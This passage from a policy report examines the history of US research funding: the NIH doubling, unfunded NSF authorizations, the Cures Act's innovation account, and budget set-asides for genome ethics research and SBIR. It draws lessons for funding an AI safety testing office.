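Still, much of the increase lasted. NIH's annual budget grew by $20.3 billion between 1998 and 2003, after adjusting for inflation. By 2015 it had lost $11.2 billion of that increase, but it has since regained some, and in 2026 three quarters of it remains. This fits Dempster and Wildavsky's finding that federal spending falls less in lean periods than it rose beforehand. Congress has also rejected a president's attempt to cut the larger budget. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $27.9 billion for NIH,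 a 41 percent cut that would have returned the agency to its 2004 budget, without adjusting for inflation. Congress provided $47.5 billion.

The number of grants can fall even when the budget barely changes. In 2025 NIH began paying for more grants in full at the start, instead of one year at a time. It expected to fund 6,095 new competing grants that year, down from 10,086 in 2024, although its total funding fell by only 0.6 percent.

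### Why a fast rise followed by a stop did harm

In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen say they think the doubling probably achieved less than the same money would have if Congress had spread it over more years. One of their reasons concerns the increase itself, and the other concerns its end.

Organizations pay more to expand quickly. If all laboratories look for trained people and equipment at once, prices rise and some new hires are a poor fit. Economists often assume that adjustment costs rise with the square of the yearly change. Under that assumption, adding $13.5 billion in ten equal yearly steps has half the adjustment cost of adding it in five, because there are twice as many steps but each is half the size and costs a quarter as much.

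The stop does its damage through what economists call the accelerator, a mechanism developed to explain why business investment swings so much more than sales. A company whose sales are growing has to buy extra machines as well as replace old ones. When sales level off, it needs only the replacements, so orders for machines can collapse even though sales haven't fallen. Freeman and Van Reenen apply the same reasoning to research, with newly hired scientists in place of machines.

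Suppose a field employs 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year. If funding grows 11 percent a year after inflation, about what NIH received, the field hires 160 people in the first year, 110 for growth and 50 to replace those who left. In the fifth year it hires 243. Then funding levels off. The field now has 1,685 scientists and needs only 84 replacements a year, so hiring drops by about two thirds without any budget cut. If funding then falls by 3 percent a year, the field hires 34 people. These drops come just as the students who entered graduate school during the boom are finishing.

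Most of the harm therefore fell on people early in their careers. Students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the hands-on work in American laboratories. Their numbers rose quickly during the doubling, and afterward they competed for a shrinking number of permanent posts. NIH's own laboratories cut their number of lead scientists by 9 percent.

Scientists also submitted more proposals from 2003 to 2006, when NIH kept the average award steady in real terms and made 20 percent fewer new awards. A laboratory that needs one grant to survive has to send about 3.3 proposals on average when 30 percent succeed, and 5.3 when 19 percent do. Sending more proposals makes sense for each laboratory, but together the extra proposals lower the success rate further and take up time that could have gone to research. Freeman and Van Reenen also suspect that scientists under this pressure propose safer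 projects.

Freeman and Van Reenen's evidence is stronger on careers than on scientific output. They report that the number of American biomedical publications grew steadily after 1999 but did not speed up, and that biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005. But research takes years to publish, and the number of articles is a poor measure of their value. Freeman and Van Reenen say it is hard to know whether slower budget growth would have produced more. Their figures don't support their claim that the later decline "largely undid" the increased funding, since they show a real rise of 66 percent followed by a real fall of 10.9 percent through 2007.

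The doubling also did not cause every problem that people blamed on it. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005, but most of that rise came outside the doubling period. Sampat, who calls the effects mixed "at best", thinks the extra money may have worsened existing weaknesses such as reviewers' caution about unusual ideas. He adds that annual budgets put NIH under pressure to spend each increase quickly.

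Freeman and Van Reenen recommend slower, steadier growth. They also suggest adding a little to each grant that universities can save and use to support researchers when funding levels off. Slower growth is politically difficult because Specter, Harkin and Porter had a surplus and a willing Congress for only a few years. A ten-year plan starting in 1998 would have been half finished when the money ran out, and NIH might have grown more smoothly but ended up much smaller. An AI testing office that tripled its staff in one year would face the same choice between fast and steady growth on a small scale, and it would need to know how much of the money was permanent before it hired people.

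### Whether other sciences paid

Because NIH grew much faster than other research agencies, many physicists and engineers believed its growth had taken money from their fields. In *Does Science Policy Matter?* (2007), the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz observed that civilian research had received a fairly constant share of civilian discretionary spending since the 1970s, whatever presidents and scientists said about priorities. On this view, the size of the discretionary budget largely determines the size of the research budget. If the share is fixed, extra growth for NIH has to reduce the growth of other research.

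In the first years of the NIH doubling, other federal research as a whole was not cut, but it grew much more slowly than NIH. Federal research and development, including defense, grew by nearly 22 percent from fiscal 1997 to 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Changing Composition of the Federal Research and Development Portfolio*. Total discretionary spending grew by about 19 percent, so the share going to research and development hardly changed. NIH's budget grew by 61 percent and accounted for almost half of the increase in research and development. The rest of federal research and development grew by about 14 percent, or roughly 7 percent after inflation.

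NSF's budget rose from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $5.3 billion in 2003, a 42 percent increase after inflation. NSF had one of its best periods while NIH's budget was doubling, and both budgets stalled afterward. Different appropriations bills funded the two agencies, so a dollar for NIH did not directly reduce the money available to NSF's subcommittee. NIH did compete with education and job training, but the Department of Education's annual appropriation rose by more than three quarters over the same five years.

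President Bush's first budget would have made the NIH doubling close to a reallocation. For fiscal 2002, he proposed raising NIH to 52 percent of all civilian research funding while other civilian research agencies stayed flat or declined, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress instead gave every agency more than he requested, and total research funding came to about $103.7 billion instead of $96.5 billion. About $1.5 billion of the total was for counterterrorism research, half of it from emergency money.

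The research share may also not work like a rule. It was far higher in the 1960s, when the government was paying for the Moon landings. Its steadiness since then could result from annual bargaining among many programs that each start from the previous year's budget, as incrementalism would predict. The discretionary total isn't fixed in advance, either. If the popularity of NIH helped persuade Congress to abandon its spending caps, the doubling enlarged the pool that other sciences drew on. But given the steady share, one research agency's gain is likely to come from another's budget in years when the total doesn't grow.

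### Four promises to NSF

The complaint that the physical sciences had fallen behind soon led to the American Competitiveness Initiative, which Bush announced in 2006. It aimed to double funding over ten years for NSF and a few other agencies, including NIST's laboratories. Freeman and Van Reenen drew lessons for this plan from NIH's experience in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*

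A 2002 law authorized NSF's budget to rise from $5.5 billion in 2003 to $9.8 billion in 2007, but Congress provided $5.9 billion in 2007. The America COMPETES Act of 2007 started again from a lower authorized level and authorized growth of 11 percent a year, which would double a budget in less than seven years. The 2010 reauthorization lowered the starting point again and cut the growth rate to under 6 percent a year, which would take about twelve years. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was the most ambitious, authorizing a 2027 budget more than double what NSF was receiving when the law passed.

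The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists the authorized, requested and appropriated amounts up to 2025. The 2026 appropriation, the latest request and the House figure come from *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social scientists.

| Fiscal year | Law | Authorized ($ million) | Requested ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Appropriated as share of authorized |
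|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | COMPETES 2007 | 6,600 | 6,429 | 6,125 | 93% |
| 2009 | COMPETES 2007 | 7,326 | 6,854 | 6,494 | 89% |
| 2010 | COMPETES 2007 | 8,132 | 7,045 | 6,873 | 85% |
| 2011 | COMPETES 2010 | 7,424 | 7,424 | 6,806 | 92% |
| 2012 | COMPETES 2010 | 7,800 | 7,767 | 7,033 | 90% |
| 2013 | COMPETES 2010 | 8,300 | 7,373 | 6,884 | 83% |
| 2023 | CHIPS and Science | 11,897 | 10,492 | 8,837 | 74% |
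| 2024 | CHIPS and Science | 15,647 | 11,315 | 9,060 | 58% |
| 2025 | CHIPS and Science | 16,707 | 10,183 | 9,060 | 54% |
| 2026 | CHIPS and Science | 17,832 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 49% |
| 2027 | CHIPS and Science | 18,919 | 3,963 | House 7,000; Senate 8,800 (proposed) | 37% or 47% |

The two COMPETES acts authorized $45.6 billion for NSF over six years, and Congress appropriated $40.2 billion, a smaller shortfall than people often suggest. The 2009 economic stimulus law gave NSF another $3.0 billion, which covered more than half of the gap. But the stimulus was a single payment, and NSF's regular budget grew by 17 percent between 2007 and 2013, far below the pace needed to double it.

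The gap after 2022 is much larger. From 2023 to 2026, Congress authorized $62.1 billion but provided $35.7 billion, plus about $1.0 billion in a supplement for 2023. The authorized amount rose each year while the budget stayed near $9 billion. Presidents also contributed to the gap. Even the Biden administration, which supported the act, never requested the full authorized amount.

NSF's supporters no longer treat the authorized figure as a realistic goal. For fiscal 2027, a coalition of universities, scientific societies and companies asked for at least $9.9 billion, according to the AAMC, an association of American medical schools that signed the letter. That is about half of the $18.9 billion the law authorizes.

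Unfunded promises also changed how NSF spent the money it had. The 2022 act put into law a new directorate for turning research into technology and authorized $3,350 million for it in 2024. The directorate received $618 million that year, from a research account that wasn't growing. Some of that went to older programs that had moved into the directorate, but any real expansion had to use money from other fields. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Joel Widder (2026) criticizes laws that gave the agency duties and "never sent the money". Widder, who has spent his career making the case for NSF, counts himself among the friends of the agency who deserve blame.

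### Where NSF's budget stands

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF's budget by 55 percent. The House bill, which the House Appropriations Committee approved by 32 votes to 28 (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026), would cut it by 20 percent. The draft that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on November 12 would raise it from $8.75 billion to about $8.8 billion. That increase, which McKenzie (2026) calls modest in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, is smaller than inflation.

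The chambers' NSF figures differ by $1.8 billion, almost half of the $3.7 billion difference between their totals for the whole bill. NSF's budget therefore depends heavily on which total the negotiators choose.

Congressional appropriations no longer guarantee what researchers receive. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that over the past year NSF held back $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget. In 2025 the president also canceled $234 million for NSF's large facilities. Congress had labeled the money as emergency funding to keep it outside the spending caps, which made it easier to approve but also let the president cancel it by deciding that there was no emergency. Widder concludes that NSF's standing with the White House has collapsed, while the appropriations committees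 "never stopped defending it".

NSF also has a small source of income that doesn't depend on the annual appropriations bill, mainly a fee that employers pay to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas. Including donations, this income was about $204 million in 2024. NSF expected it to reach $240 million in 2026, while the administration was asking Congress to cut the agency's appropriation by more than half.

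### The chip subsidies in the same law

The CHIPS and Science Act did appropriate $52.7 billion for semiconductors over several years, including $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States. It also created a tax credit for companies that built such factories. Companies could plan around the appropriated money because no later Congress had to vote for it. Congress designated it as emergency spending, so it took nothing from any subcommittee's share. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the act would add about $79 billion to deficits over ten years, so future taxpayers will pay for most of it.

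NSF received the $200 million that the semiconductor part of the law provided for training chip workers. The research part authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, but if either chamber's bill for 2027 becomes law, NSF will have received only a little over half of that.

Chip companies had several advantages over scientists in 2022. A chip shortage had stopped production at car factories the year before, which gave the public a concrete reason to care. The companies could also build elsewhere. When Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for a large Ohio factory in June 2022, while the bill was stuck, legislators could see which jobs were at risk. Universities also bring jobs to every state, but they can't credibly threaten to move abroad. Finally, chip subsidies were a one-time payment, which is easier to justify as an emergency measure than a permanent increase in an agency's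 budget. A safety institute could make the same argument for computing equipment, but not for salaries, which recur every year.

### Why NIH got the money

The overall budget explains part of the difference. Total discretionary spending rose by about half between 1998 and 2003, so Congress could double NIH's budget and still increase most other programs. The COMPETES acts came at worse times. A recession began within months of the first, and in 2011 Congress adopted caps that pushed discretionary spending down from about $1.35 trillion to $1.2 trillion in two years. The CHIPS and Science Act had one year before the 2024 and 2025 caps took effect.

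But a growing total budget can't be the whole explanation. Between 2015 and 2023, when the government ran continuous deficits, NIH's budget grew by 27 percent after inflation. NSF's regular budget shrank by 4 percent, though it grew by 7 percent if the one-time supplement for 2023 is included. Both agencies had grown quickly in the surplus years, so a growing total seems to have been enough to help NSF, while NIH could also grow without one.

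NIH had two advantages in those leaner years that NSF lacked. Patients' groups asked Congress for money for particular diseases, and no comparable group of voters is waiting for a result in chemistry or mathematics. NIH's leading supporters also sat on the committees that provide money, so in the 1990s Specter, Harkin and Porter could turn their support into funding. The members of Congress most responsible for NSF's promises sat on the science committees, which don't provide money.

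Two agencies are too few to separate these causes with confidence. NIH was also about four times the size of NSF when the doubling began, and it had had support from both parties for decades. Still, the bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI resembles the promises to NSF much more than the doubling of NIH. It comes from the same House science committee that worked on the COMPETES acts.

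## The 21st Century Cures Act: research money paid for by a public health fund

After its budget doubled, NIH received one more special increase, and this time Congress decided in advance where the money would come from. The 21st Century Cures Act, which President Obama signed in December 2016, provided $4.8 billion over ten years for four NIH research projects. The House passed it 392 to 26 and the Senate 94 to 5. The largest share of the money came from the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which pays for vaccination, anti-smoking campaigns and other disease prevention.

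### How the account worked

The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Cures Act* (2016) directed the Treasury to move a fixed sum each year into a new NIH Innovation Account. NIH couldn't spend the money until Congress released it in that year's appropriations bill. The Congressional Budget Office subtracted the released amount from its estimate of the bill's cost, so the money didn't count against the bill's spending limit.

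The subtraction gave appropriators a reason to release the promised money. A subcommittee that released $496 million for NIH in 2018 could still spend its whole limit on other programs, and withholding the money would have gained it nothing because the act barred any other use. Congress released every dollar on schedule from fiscal 2017 through 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSF's authorized funding had no such arrangement, and the agency received about half of the authorized amount in 2026.

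The subtraction applied to Congress's own procedural limits as well as to the spending caps set by law. A new law that copied it would therefore still work in a year without caps, such as fiscal 2027.

The act fixed yearly amounts for each project:

- $1,800 million for cancer research, ending in 2023
- $1,511 million for the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain
- $1,455 million for precision medicine, chiefly the All of Us study, which collects health records and DNA from volunteers across the country
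- $30 million for research on adult stem cells, ending in 2020

NIH normally has one year to commit its budget, but it could carry unspent Cures Act money forward without a time limit. The arrangement expired on September 30, 2026. Two smaller accounts worked the same way and provided $500 million to the Food and Drug Administration and $1 billion to states for the opioid crisis.

### Where the $6.3 billion came from

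The Congressional Budget Office's *Direct Spending And Revenue Effects For H.R. 34* (2016) lists the offsets for all three accounts.

| Offset | Savings, 2017–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and Public Health Fund | $3,500 million | 56% |
| Medicare, Medicaid and smaller provisions, net | $1,302 million | 21% |
| Sales from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve | $1,040 million | 16% |
| Unused health insurance money for US territories | $464 million | 7% |

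The budget office counted $464 million in savings from the last item, cancelling the territories' money, but expected no fall in actual spending, so the cancellation cost nobody anything. The oil sales raised cash from a public asset, and the government can sell each barrel only once.

In 2015, the House passed an earlier version of the act that relied on Medicare, Medicaid and oil for funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6* (2015). So other sources were possible, although the Prevention Fund became the main one.

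The offsets also determined how much research money was available each year. The American Institute of Physics suggested at the time that their timing had perhaps influenced the uneven yearly amounts. The budget office's figures leave little doubt that it did, because the savings exceed the transfers by exactly $1 million in each of the ten years. In 2023 the cut to the Prevention Fund reached $1,000 million, and NIH's money peaked at $1,085 million. In 2025 the cut was zero, and NIH got $127 million. Funding this uneven is poorly suited to a ten-year study of the brain.

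The money was additional for NIH, at least on paper, but more than half of it was reallocated within the Department of Health and Human Services, which contains both NIH and the Prevention Fund. The fund's loss was hard to see because most of it came out of planned increases. The fund received $1,000 million in 2017, and the law then in force would have doubled that by 2022. The Cures Act took the fund below its 2017 level only in 2018 and 2019, by $100 million a year. The other $3,300 million came out of the planned increases.

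Even the small visible cut took money from specific programs. In 2018 the fund's payments to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell by $90 million. Programs for diabetes prevention and heart disease each lost about $20 million, and a program on racial differences in health lost all $51 million it had received from the fund. Congress could still support these programs through ordinary appropriations.

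Public health groups objected. Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for disease prevention, said it was "deeply disappointed", according to Fortune's *Everything You Need to Know About the Massive Health Reform Law* (2016). Some groups likely to benefit had misgivings too. The Endocrine Society's *Summary of Provisions in Cures Act*, written for hormone researchers and doctors, listed the new NIH money as a "pro" and the cuts to the fund as a "con". But opposing the bill meant opposing money for cancer research, and only 31 members of Congress voted no.

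### A standing promise, cut five times

The Prevention Fund was supposed to be safe from this. Public health advocates had wanted money that did not depend on annual votes, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave them a permanent mandatory appropriation, set to start at $500 million and reach $2 billion a year from 2015 onward. The Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024) tracks how that schedule changed. Amounts are in millions of dollars, before small automatic cuts.

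| Fiscal year | 2010 schedule | After a 2012 tax law | After the Cures Act | Current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2018 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 900 | 900 |
| 2020 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,525 |

Congress has amended the fund five times, mostly to pay for other things. Each of the larger cuts left funding for the distant years at $2 billion a year, and a later Congress then used that money as an offset. The date for reaching the full amount has moved from 2015 to 2022, then to 2025, and now to 2030. The law provided $14.8 billion of the $26.8 billion that the 2010 schedule had promised for 2013 through 2026.

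In 2013 the health secretary also took $454 million from the fund, almost half of that year's money, to enroll people in the new health insurance plans. Supporters and opponents of the fund both complained. Since 2014 Congress has decided each year which programs receive the money, so appropriators now treat the fund much like the rest of their budget.

Mandatory status did protect the fund's existence. The fund has paid out every year since 2010, despite several attempts at repeal. Unlike an annual appropriation, which expires unless Congress renews it, a permanent one continues until Congress passes a law to end it. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposes to eliminate the fund, which would also require a law.

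But mandatory status did much less to protect the fund's size, because no particular person has a right to the money, as a pensioner has to a pension. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026) explains that when Congress fails to pay for an entitlement such as Medicaid, the people it owes may be able to go to court. Nobody has a similar claim when an anti-smoking campaign isn't funded. CDC also runs the Vaccines for Children program, whose mandatory budget, about $6.1 billion in 2026, depends on what eligible children need. The Prevention Fund instead gets a fixed sum, which lawmakers can lower by changing a number.

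In 2023, 111 health organizations wrote to a Senate committee to oppose further cuts to the fund. They mostly argued on behalf of state health departments and the general public, which put them in a weaker position than the pensioners Pierson studied.

### Whether the fund added anything

The 2010 law directs the secretary to use the fund to raise spending on prevention above its 2008 level. Inflation alone makes that level easier to exceed every year, so the rule does little to stop Congress from cutting ordinary appropriations in response.

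CDC has received more than four fifths of the fund's money. Yet its budget for core public health work, adjusted for inflation, did not exceed the 2010 level in any year through 2023. Public health advocates say this is because the fund's money replaced regular appropriations. The budget figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because CDC's budget might have shrunk even if the fund had never existed, especially under the spending caps that began in fiscal 2012.

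The fiscal 2026 budget is better evidence. The fund's scheduled amount rose that year, and Congress gave CDC $212 million more from it. But CDC's ordinary appropriation fell by $232 million, leaving its core budget slightly lower, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). The switch is clearest in chronic disease programs, whose payments from the fund rose from $241 million to $449 million while their total budget fell from $1,434 million to $1,433 million.

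The public health fund that Congress cut to help medical research also helped appropriators, because each extra dollar from the fund let them spend a dollar of their limited total on something else.

### The cliff at the BRAIN Initiative and All of Us

The same thing happened to the BRAIN Initiative, one of the projects the Cures Act was meant to enlarge. The initiative had a regular budget, or base, spread across ten NIH institutes, and the Cures money was supposed to add to it. The figures through 2025 are from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and the 2026 figures are from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

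| Fiscal year | Cures money ($ million) | Base ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 152 | 468 | 620 |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |
| 2027, if the base stays level | 0 | 234 | 234 |

In 2023 the Cures money rose by $298 million and Congress cut the program's regular funding by $238 million, so four fifths of the increase replaced regular funding. The cut could reasonably be defended as a one-time measure, because without it the program would have grown by almost half in a year and then shrunk again. But Congress did not restore the regular funding when the Cures money fell in 2024, and the program lost 41 percent of its budget.

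NIH could have evened out the peak by carrying money forward, which it was allowed to do. If Congress had kept the base at $468 million and NIH had spread the Cures money evenly over 2023 to 2026, BRAIN would have had about $695 million a year. Congress would have had to provide $948 million more in regular appropriations over the four years, money it instead had available for other purposes.

Funding for All of Us fell further. The program had $541 million in 2023, according to the Friends of All of Us Research Program's *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026), a letter from universities, patient groups and companies. The Cures Act supplied $419 million of that, and the regular budget supplied the other $122 million. If the regular budget had stayed at that level, the total would have been $357 million in 2024, $158 million in 2025 and $153 million in 2026,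 which matches the 72 percent fall over three years given in the letter. The study has since enrolled fewer people, collected less data and delayed its plans for children.

Other parts of the government have covered some of the gap. In 2026, other NIH offices and two other federal agencies put about $106 million into the study, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Funding and Research Partnerships*. That money comes out of their own budgets and pays mainly for work they want done. The program began with outside money but now depends partly on funds reallocated within NIH.

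Neither program had secured replacement money for 2027 by early December 2026, when Congress had not yet passed a full-year health budget. The administration proposed $113.8 million for All of Us, and the program expects $122 million. Supporters asked for close to the 2023 amount. For BRAIN, 150 organizations requested $468 million, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That equals its 2022 base, so they are asking Congress to undo the 2023 cut.

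Everyone involved had known for ten years when the money would end. Alice Luo Clayton, a former adviser to BRAIN who now runs a brain research foundation, told The Transmitter that it was not a surprise. Knowing the date didn't help much, because the appropriators who could replace the money had the same limits in 2026 as in any other year.

### What a similar account would do for a testing body

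The Cures account has advantages over an ordinary authorization. It began paying in the fiscal year the act passed, and it paid the promised amounts under three presidents. NIH knew the yearly figures long in advance. Such funding would be a great improvement for a body like CAISI, which has had three flat budgets and a stopgap.

Its weaknesses matter more for an organization made up mostly of staff. If Congress gave CAISI an extra $74 million a year for ten years, its annual budget would reach the $84 million that IFP recommends. The account would cost $740 million, about a fifth of what the Cures Act took from the Prevention Fund. CAISI could employ roughly 185 people, but in the eleventh year it could afford only about 22 if its regular appropriation stayed at $10 million. Many would leave well before then, since engineers with offers from AI companies have little reason to stay until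 the money runs out. If appropriators treated the regular $10 million as they treated BRAIN's base, CAISI might not be able to keep even those 22.

Francis Collins, then NIH's director, made a similar point to senators in 2015. He agreed that steady annual increases, ranging from 3.7 percent to inflation plus 4 or 5 percent, would be better than a larger temporary sum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)*.

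Like the Commerce Department's fund for one-time costs, a temporary account suits equipment better than salaries. If Congress did use one to pay staff, it could release each year's money only if the regular appropriation had not fallen, and shrink the account gradually over its last three or four years while raising the regular budget. Any later appropriations law could override these safeguards, but they would force lawmakers to make any cut to the regular budget openly.

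Lawmakers would need to choose the offset with the same care. Those who want to fund AI safety without political opposition will look for mandatory money that no specific group is entitled to, as they did in 2016. The sum would be small by federal standards, and the people running the program that lost it might not know for years how much it had lost.

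## Reserving a share: ethics research in the Human Genome Project

The Cures Act's fixed sums ran out after ten years, but a set-aside share of a budget can last as long as the budget does. Since the early 1990s, American genome scientists have had to share their research money with people who study the social effects of genetics. This arrangement is the closest precedent for reserving part of public AI research money for safety.

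### From a press conference to a law

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. NIH and the Department of Energy ran the American part, which they expected to cost about $3 billion. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was the first head of NIH's share. At a press conference in October 1988, he announced on his own authority that some of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society.

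Watson had good reasons to reserve money for ethics research. Eugenics movements had used ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilization in the United States and mass murder in Europe. Two official planning studies had already raised ethical questions, and Congress was more likely to keep paying for a project whose leaders took them seriously. Even so, the ethics program's director later said it began "almost as an afterthought", according to the genome institute at NIH (NHGRI 2014).

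NIH first reserved 3 percent of its genome budget for ethics research, and the share reached 5 percent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Energy Department promised no share until Al Gore, then a senator, pressed one of its officials at a 1989 hearing for "a comparable commitment of money". It then reserved 3 percent.

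In June 1993 Congress required NIH to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its genome center's budget on ethical and legal issues. NIH was already spending that much, so the law took no extra money from the scientists at first, but the director could no longer spend less.

The Energy Department's share remained agency policy rather than law, and the department eventually closed its ethics program. NIH's program is still running. Its legal minimum probably helped, although the department's program was also weaker in other ways. For example, a single employee still ran it in 2000.

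### Who paid, and how much

Each year Congress appropriates money for the genome institute, and the institute reserves for ethics research at least 5 percent of the money it awards to outside researchers. The institute's own laboratories don't contribute. Nobody has to request the ethics money or vote on it separately. The genome scientists bear the cost and can see exactly how large it is.

The program cost $1.57 million in fiscal 1990. By the end of fiscal 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million on it, and the Energy Department had spent $18.2 million on its own version. NIH spent $18.9 million in 2016 and, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), $23.5 million in 2023. That increase was slightly smaller than the rise in consumer prices over those years.

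| Fiscal year | Institute's outside research budget | 5 percent minimum | Ethics program | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391 million | $19.6 million | $21 million | 5.4% |
| 2019 | $405 million | $20.3 million | $21 million | 5.2% |
| 2020 | $430 million | $21.5 million | $22 million | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $437 million | $21.9 million | $23 million | 5.3% |

Over these four years the outside research budget grew by $46 million, and about $2 million of the increase went to ethics. The ethics program never received much more than the law required. The minimum protected the program from cuts, but the institute could also easily turn down requests for more money by pointing to it.

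A typical NIH research grant costs roughly $600,000 a year, so $23.5 million would pay for about 40 more genomics grants. Unsuccessful applicants can't tell whether they would have received one. Researchers in the field know about the rule, though, and some early participants and observers described the ethics money as an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson accepted to get on with the science.

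Other countries copied the idea. In 2001 the Dutch government put €189 million into genomics and reserved 4 percent, about €7.6 million, for its ethical, social, economic and legal aspects. Norway's research council has reserved 2 to 5 percent for similar work in some of its biotechnology and nanotechnology programs.

### What the money produced

By September 1991 the NIH program had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences. A workshop that January covered, among other topics, how to keep genetic information private and stop employers and insurers from using it to discriminate. Over three decades the field has produced thousands of articles and books, better consent forms, policies on sharing genomic data, and trained specialists.

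The program's influence on law is harder to measure. In 1992 its insurance task force passed recommendations to the White House group working on health care reform, which included them in its 1993 bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as a preexisting condition. Dolan and colleagues also give the program some credit for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genes. They give it some credit, too, for evidence that helped persuade the Supreme Court to reject patents on natural DNA. They work at a center the program funds, so they have an interest in a generous account. Congress might have passed both laws without the program, since genetic discrimination worried many voters.

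Critics said from the start that the program was badly designed for changing policy. In 1992, a House committee recommended that Congress create an advisory commission and pay for it with part of the ethics money, because the existing programs mainly supported academic research. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) included a chapter on the program subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?" Benowitz reports in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings of Stanford thought the program had failed to create a "regulatory arena" for genetic testing.

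The work also lagged behind the science. NIH first funded centers dedicated to turning ethics research into policy in September 2004, after the project had finished sequencing the genome. The 2008 act came 17 years after the workshop that had put discrimination on the agenda. Other critics, by contrast, thought that researchers who studied technologies too early had to speculate about harms, and that their warnings could mislead the public.

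The program's defenders reply that a grant program shouldn't have to prove that it changed policy. In 2005 the institute's own advisers pointed out that its legal position prevented the program from developing policy recommendations for the country. Dolan and colleagues add that almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology existed before 1990, so policymakers would have had little to work from. But they accept part of the criticism, and want NIH to decide who is responsible for turning research into policy and to stop expecting professors to do it without training or support.

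These arguments apply only partly to AI. A share that pays for university grants would produce knowledge and trained people, which AI testing needs. But it wouldn't create an office that can test a new model in the week before its release unless the law assigned the money to one.

### Depending on the program under study

Recipients of the ethics money depended on the institute whose work they were examining. At first, the ethics program had an outside working group that could form task forces and propose policies. In early 1996, Francis Collins, then head of the genome center, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned and accused the center of interfering with the group's budget and statements.

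Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". He and his counterpart at the Energy Department then ordered an outside evaluation. The evaluators found that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body and recommended a separate committee to advise the health secretary on policy. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. The advisory groups that followed mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

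Dolan and colleagues suggest two explanations. Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group that set its own agenda, or the evaluation may have moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it, including an advisory committee on genetic testing that the health secretary chartered in 1998. Both could be true. NIH kept spending 5 percent throughout, so the budget rule doesn't help decide between them. A set-aside protects an amount of money, but whoever runs the host program can still decide how much the recipients may criticize it.

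Andrews also reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Watson may have been joking, and Andrews had fallen out with the program. But a program's leaders have a reason to prefer harmless ethics research if they must pay for it.

The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly replaced Andrews, called a split of 95 percent for mapping and 5 percent for social consequences "absurd" and asked, "What about 50:50?" His question shows the weakness of any fixed share. Watson did not choose 3 or 5 percent by estimating how much ethics research the country needed.

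### A set-aside with organized recipients

A reserved share can grow much further, as it did in the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR). Congress created SBIR in 1982 and required large research agencies to reserve part of their outside research budgets for small companies. Most started at 0.2 percent. Congress later raised the requirement to 1.25 percent, then 2.5 percent, and then 3.2 percent.

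The current rule covers the 11 agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research. The six that spend at least $1 billion must reserve another 0.45 percent for a related program in which companies work with universities or other research institutions. Together the two programs awarded about $5.1 billion in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). That is more than 200 times what NIH spends on genome ethics.

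Research universities opposed the set-aside in 1982, and their associations have fought later increases. They argue that the set-aside moves money from open competition, where small companies can already apply, to projects that might not have won. Universities have the most to lose because they perform much of the outside research to which the percentage applies. An agency with $2 billion of outside research has to reserve $73 million, and in a year when its budget doesn't grow, any increase in the percentage means fewer grants for everyone else.

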